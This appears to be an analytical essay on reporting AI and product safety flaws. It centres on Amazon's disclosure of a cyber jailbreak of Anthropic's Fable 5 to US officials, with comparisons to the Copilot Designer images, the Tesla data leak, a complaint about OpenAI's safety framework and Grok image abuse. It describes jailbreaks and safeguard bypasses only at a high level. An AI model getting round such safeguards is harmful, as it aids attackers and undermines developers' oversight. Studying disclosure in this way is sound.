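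Moussouris is well qualified to judge. She sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and she helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure. But Anthropic chose her, and she had spent years opposing broad export controls on security work. She also seems to have been too pessimistic about a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, though, as she predicted, it also interrupts more harmless coding.

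The government's experts have not settled the dispute either. The official who spoke to Axios said CAISI had found the first changes inadequate, but Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if the safeguards were strong in general but weak against this technique. Outsiders can't check, because CAISI has reportedly been ordered not to publish.

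### Other reasons for the order

Amazon's report may have triggered a step that some officials already wanted. Nolan cites a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and the administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecoms company, of links to China. The company named in press accounts denied any such link. Administration officials also told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order on AI security that Trump had signed ten days earlier.

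Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. A White House official told Axios that this was unrelated to Fable 5. But officials who felt Anthropic had let them down before were unlikely to give it the benefit of the doubt.

Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would be the best possible justification for the government's haste. Nolan notes that it was unclear what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was right, attackers were already exploiting the flaw and Amazon was right not to wait, though there is no sign that Amazon knew of the suspicion.

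### Amazon as investor, host and rival

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It also sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, AWS, and builds competing models.

Amazon's interests conflicted. As an investor, it stood to lose from an order that took Anthropic's best product off the market shortly before a planned share sale, but as a rival it stood to gain. As a host, it had a reason to worry about criminals using Fable 5 through its servers, and it also does a lot of business with the government. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the flagged behaviour wasn't unique to Anthropic's models. Jassy had told Bessent something similar when he included other companies' models in his warning, which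 is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt one competitor.

Amazon's technical staff were well placed to find the flaw, and a mixed motive doesn't make their finding false. But because of that motive, officials should have asked someone neutral to judge how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do. It is unclear whether the NSA's review, which took less than a day, covered this.

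Amazon's standing probably affected the result more than its motives did. Few people who find a flaw can reach the Treasury secretary on the day they ask. Barton-Cooper reported a far graver danger to xAI, involving help with a chemical weapon, and got an automated reply. He wrote to a developer rather than a government, so the cases aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a report's effect can depend more on who sends it than on what it contains.

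### Whether Amazon should have reported it

Amazon told Anthropic, but gave it very little time. Fable 5 had been public for two days when Jassy spoke to Bessent. Kahn could not establish when Amazon first contacted Anthropic, so the company may have had only hours to respond. Without a refusal from Anthropic or evidence of an attack, waiting a few more days would have been reasonable. Anthropic could have used that time to run the comparison with weaker models, so that officials heard both sides before they decided.

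The finding was barely severe enough to justify a report. A new model with exceptional hacking skills had a flaw in its safeguards, and on 11 June nobody could be sure how serious the flaw was. That uncertainty justified asking a competent authority about it in confidence, but not presenting the flaw as an emergency. It is unclear whether Amazon presented it that way or officials drew that conclusion themselves.

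Bessent was an understandable choice of recipient but a poor one. He had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the risk to banks, and White House officials had sent Jassy to him. But he is not a technical expert, and he had political colleagues with grievances against Anthropic. A report to CAISI would have given the evidence to people who could reproduce it. CAISI has no enforcement powers, which would have helped here because the testing would have come before the decision to escalate.

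The administration's response was out of proportion to the public evidence. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking it to reverse the order, partly because defenders had lost a tool they used to find and fix vulnerabilities. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that Congress had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, quoted in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), pointed out that the order stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

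The case for the government is that Anthropic could restore a model it had switched off, but nobody could have undone a successful attack on a hospital or a power grid. That would justify a pause of a few days while experts tested the jailbreak. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator thezvi believes that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable down when the government asked. Complying seems right if officials were prepared to explain their concern and end the pause quickly. But they gave Anthropic no details and kept the controls in place for 18 days.

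Amazon was probably entitled to raise its concern but should have given Anthropic more time, and most of the blame for what followed belongs to the officials. Finders can still learn from Amazon's case to compare a model's output with that of weaker models. If Amazon's report had done this for Fable 5, officials would have found it harder to treat the jailbreak as a unique danger.

The report stayed confidential for about a day. Amazon published nothing, but after the government acted publicly, Anthropic defended itself in a public statement that outlined the technique. Moussouris's post gave the wording three days later. This did little harm because weaker models could do the same work anyway. If the finding had been a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons, a public argument over its severity could have spread the method. Before handing over something that dangerous, a finder should ask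 the authority how it would explain any action it took.

The dispute led to some lasting changes. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, started drafting the severity scale with Amazon and others, and opened its reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks. Other developers may have become more guarded. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic said in its prospectus that government actions could cost it revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

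### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, had much less money, legal support and government attention than Amazon. In late 2023 he was testing Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, which runs on OpenAI's model DALL-E 3, in his own time. He found that it produced violent and sexualised images, sometimes from harmless prompts. For instance, a request that mentioned only a car accident could return images of women in underwear beside wrecked cars.

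Jones reported his concerns inside Microsoft in December 2023. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, which did not reply, so he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw DALL-E 3. Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter, and he did. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general, and he later met Senate staff.

On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the chair of the FTC and to Microsoft's board, and made both letters public. He told the FTC that he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer until it had better safeguards. Failing that, he wanted Microsoft to add a warning and stop rating the Android app as suitable for everyone. He asked the board for an independent review of how the company handled reports about AI.

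Microsoft said that it had investigated Jones's earlier report and that his techniques did not bypass its safety filters. But CNBC reproduced many of the images, and within days Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts CNBC and Jones had used. Other prompts still produced violent images. The FTC confirmed it had received the letter but would not comment further.

Jones had weak legal protection. No federal law specifically protects employees who report a company to the FTC, a gap that Schakowsky's bill would fill. Washington State courts let employees sue if an employer dismisses them for reporting serious misconduct, but Jones would have had to show that the images were more than a quality problem. Reports at the time mention pressure to delete the LinkedIn post but no dismissal.

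Jones met most of De George's conditions. He told the company, waited three months and went to the board. The harm was less serious than that from a weapon or a crash, but publishing examples did little to help anyone cause it, since users could already type the same prompts. The timing suggests that press coverage prompted Microsoft to act when his internal reports had not. Whether a confidential letter to the FTC would have worked is unknown, because he never tried one.

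### Lukasz Krupski and the Tesla files

In 2019 Lukasz Krupski, a service technician at Tesla in Norway, burned his hands putting out a car fire at a Tesla event. Elon Musk thanked him by email, and Krupski wrote back about safety problems at his workplace. He says that managers then harassed him for going over their heads, and that Tesla eventually dismissed him because of his complaints.

Krupski had found that he could open large amounts of confidential company data with his work account. He gave about 100 gigabytes of it to the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which began publishing its findings in May 2023. The files covered 2015 to March 2022 and contained more than 2,400 customer complaints about unintended acceleration and more than 1,500 about braking, including reports of cars braking hard for no reason while driver-assistance features were in use. They also contained personal details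 of tens of thousands of employees.

Krupski also took his concerns to data protection officials, and said that investigators from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had interviewed him several times.

Norway's Working Environment Act let Krupski report wrongdoing to a public authority without going to his employer first. Employees may also go to the press if the matter is of public interest, but they must normally have raised it internally or have good reason not to. His complaints about workplace safety don't clearly count as a report about driver-assistance software. The volume of data was also a problem. Customer complaints about sudden braking were relevant to public safety, but his colleagues' personal details were relevant only as proof that Tesla had stored them carelessly.

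Tesla called the source of the leak a disgruntled former employee. In an August 2023 data breach notice covering more than 75,000 people, Tesla wrote that it had sued two former employees over the leak. It said the lawsuits had led to the seizure of their devices and court orders against further use of the data. The notice gives no names, but Krupski had publicly identified himself as the source by the end of that year. He brought his own case against Tesla over his treatment.

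In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars to add stronger checks that drivers were paying attention. NHTSA had opened the investigation behind the recall in August 2021, almost two years before Handelsblatt first reported on Krupski's files. Investigators may have learned something new about the complaints from the files, but no public evidence shows that the files changed the outcome.

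### Complaints by outside groups

Outside groups can complain without inside access because developers now have to publish more about safety. In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it was treating the model as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its own safety framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that the framework required extra safeguards to keep the model from acting against its users' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. If so, OpenAI violated SB 53, which required it to follow the framework.

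OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. The state attorney general's office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The Midas Project had based its allegation on OpenAI's own documents, so it did not risk breaking a confidentiality agreement or revealing a dangerous technique. Relying on those documents made the complaint legally safe but limited what it could prove, because only somebody with access to internal test results could show whether the model was too weak to need the safeguards.

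In another case, officials received a warning months before the worst harm. In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and other groups asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate xAI's Grok image and video tool, which had a mode for sexual content. The groups feared that people would use it to make sexual images of real people without consent. Around the new year, users of the social network X did this on a very large scale, and some of the images appeared to show children. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January 2026 and two days later ordered xAI to stop. xAI restricted the feature that week.

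Officials acted quickly once the harm was visible to everyone, but the public record shows no comparable response to the August letter. They may have begun work that they never announced, or a prediction of misuse may not have seemed urgent when there were few known victims.

### The cases compared

| Case | Earlier notice to the developer | Recipient | Legal cover | Cost to the finder | Result |
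|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: jailbreak of Fable 5, 2026 | Yes, by at most about two days | Treasury secretary and other officials, in private | Whistleblower laws don't protect companies like Amazon; contract terms unknown | Little known beyond criticism | Both models offline for almost three weeks; a new classifier |
| Jones: harmful images from Copilot Designer, 2024 | Yes, about three months | FTC, Congress and the public | Weak | Pressure to delete a post | Microsoft blocked some prompts; no announced FTC action |
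| Krupski: Tesla complaints and employee data, 2023 | Workplace safety complaints; less clear for driver assistance | Press, data protection officials, NHTSA | Norwegian law, with stricter terms for going to the press | By his account, harassment and dismissal; litigation | Data breach notices; no proven effect on the recall |
| Midas Project: OpenAI's safety framework, 2026 | Not needed to check published documents | The public and, through its allegation, California's attorney general | No duty of secrecy | None known | OpenAI disputed the claim; no confirmed investigation |
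| Consumer groups: sexual images from Grok, 2025 | Not clear | FTC and state attorneys general, in public | No duty of secrecy | None known | No visible action until widespread abuse five months later |

Officials acted most drastically on the jailbreak whose severity is most in doubt, not on the graver finding, and they had other reasons to act. The personal harm to those who disclosed didn't match the value of their information either. Krupski, who had the least power of anyone in the table, appears to have suffered the most. Krupski and Jones both relied on publicity, so neither case shows what happens to an insider who tells only a regulator.

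These five cases are a poor guide to how often reporting works. People hear about a report when the finder publishes it, the developer retaliates or a government does something dramatic. When an employee tells an agency about a flaw, and the developer fixes it after a call from the agency, all three have reasons to keep quiet.

Publicly known cases can give a misleading picture of how often confidential reports go badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that finders make 100 confidential reports, of which 80 lead to a quiet fix and 20 go badly. If one in 40 of the successes and half of the failures become public, outsiders see two successes and ten failures. They would conclude that 83% of reports go badly, when the true figure is 20%. The bias could also run the other way, because the public may never learn that an agency ignored a confidential report unless the finder complains.

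Official statistics would help more than further anecdotes. From 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about reports from covered employees. The figures will cover only one state and a narrow group of employees, but they should include some reports that the press never covered.
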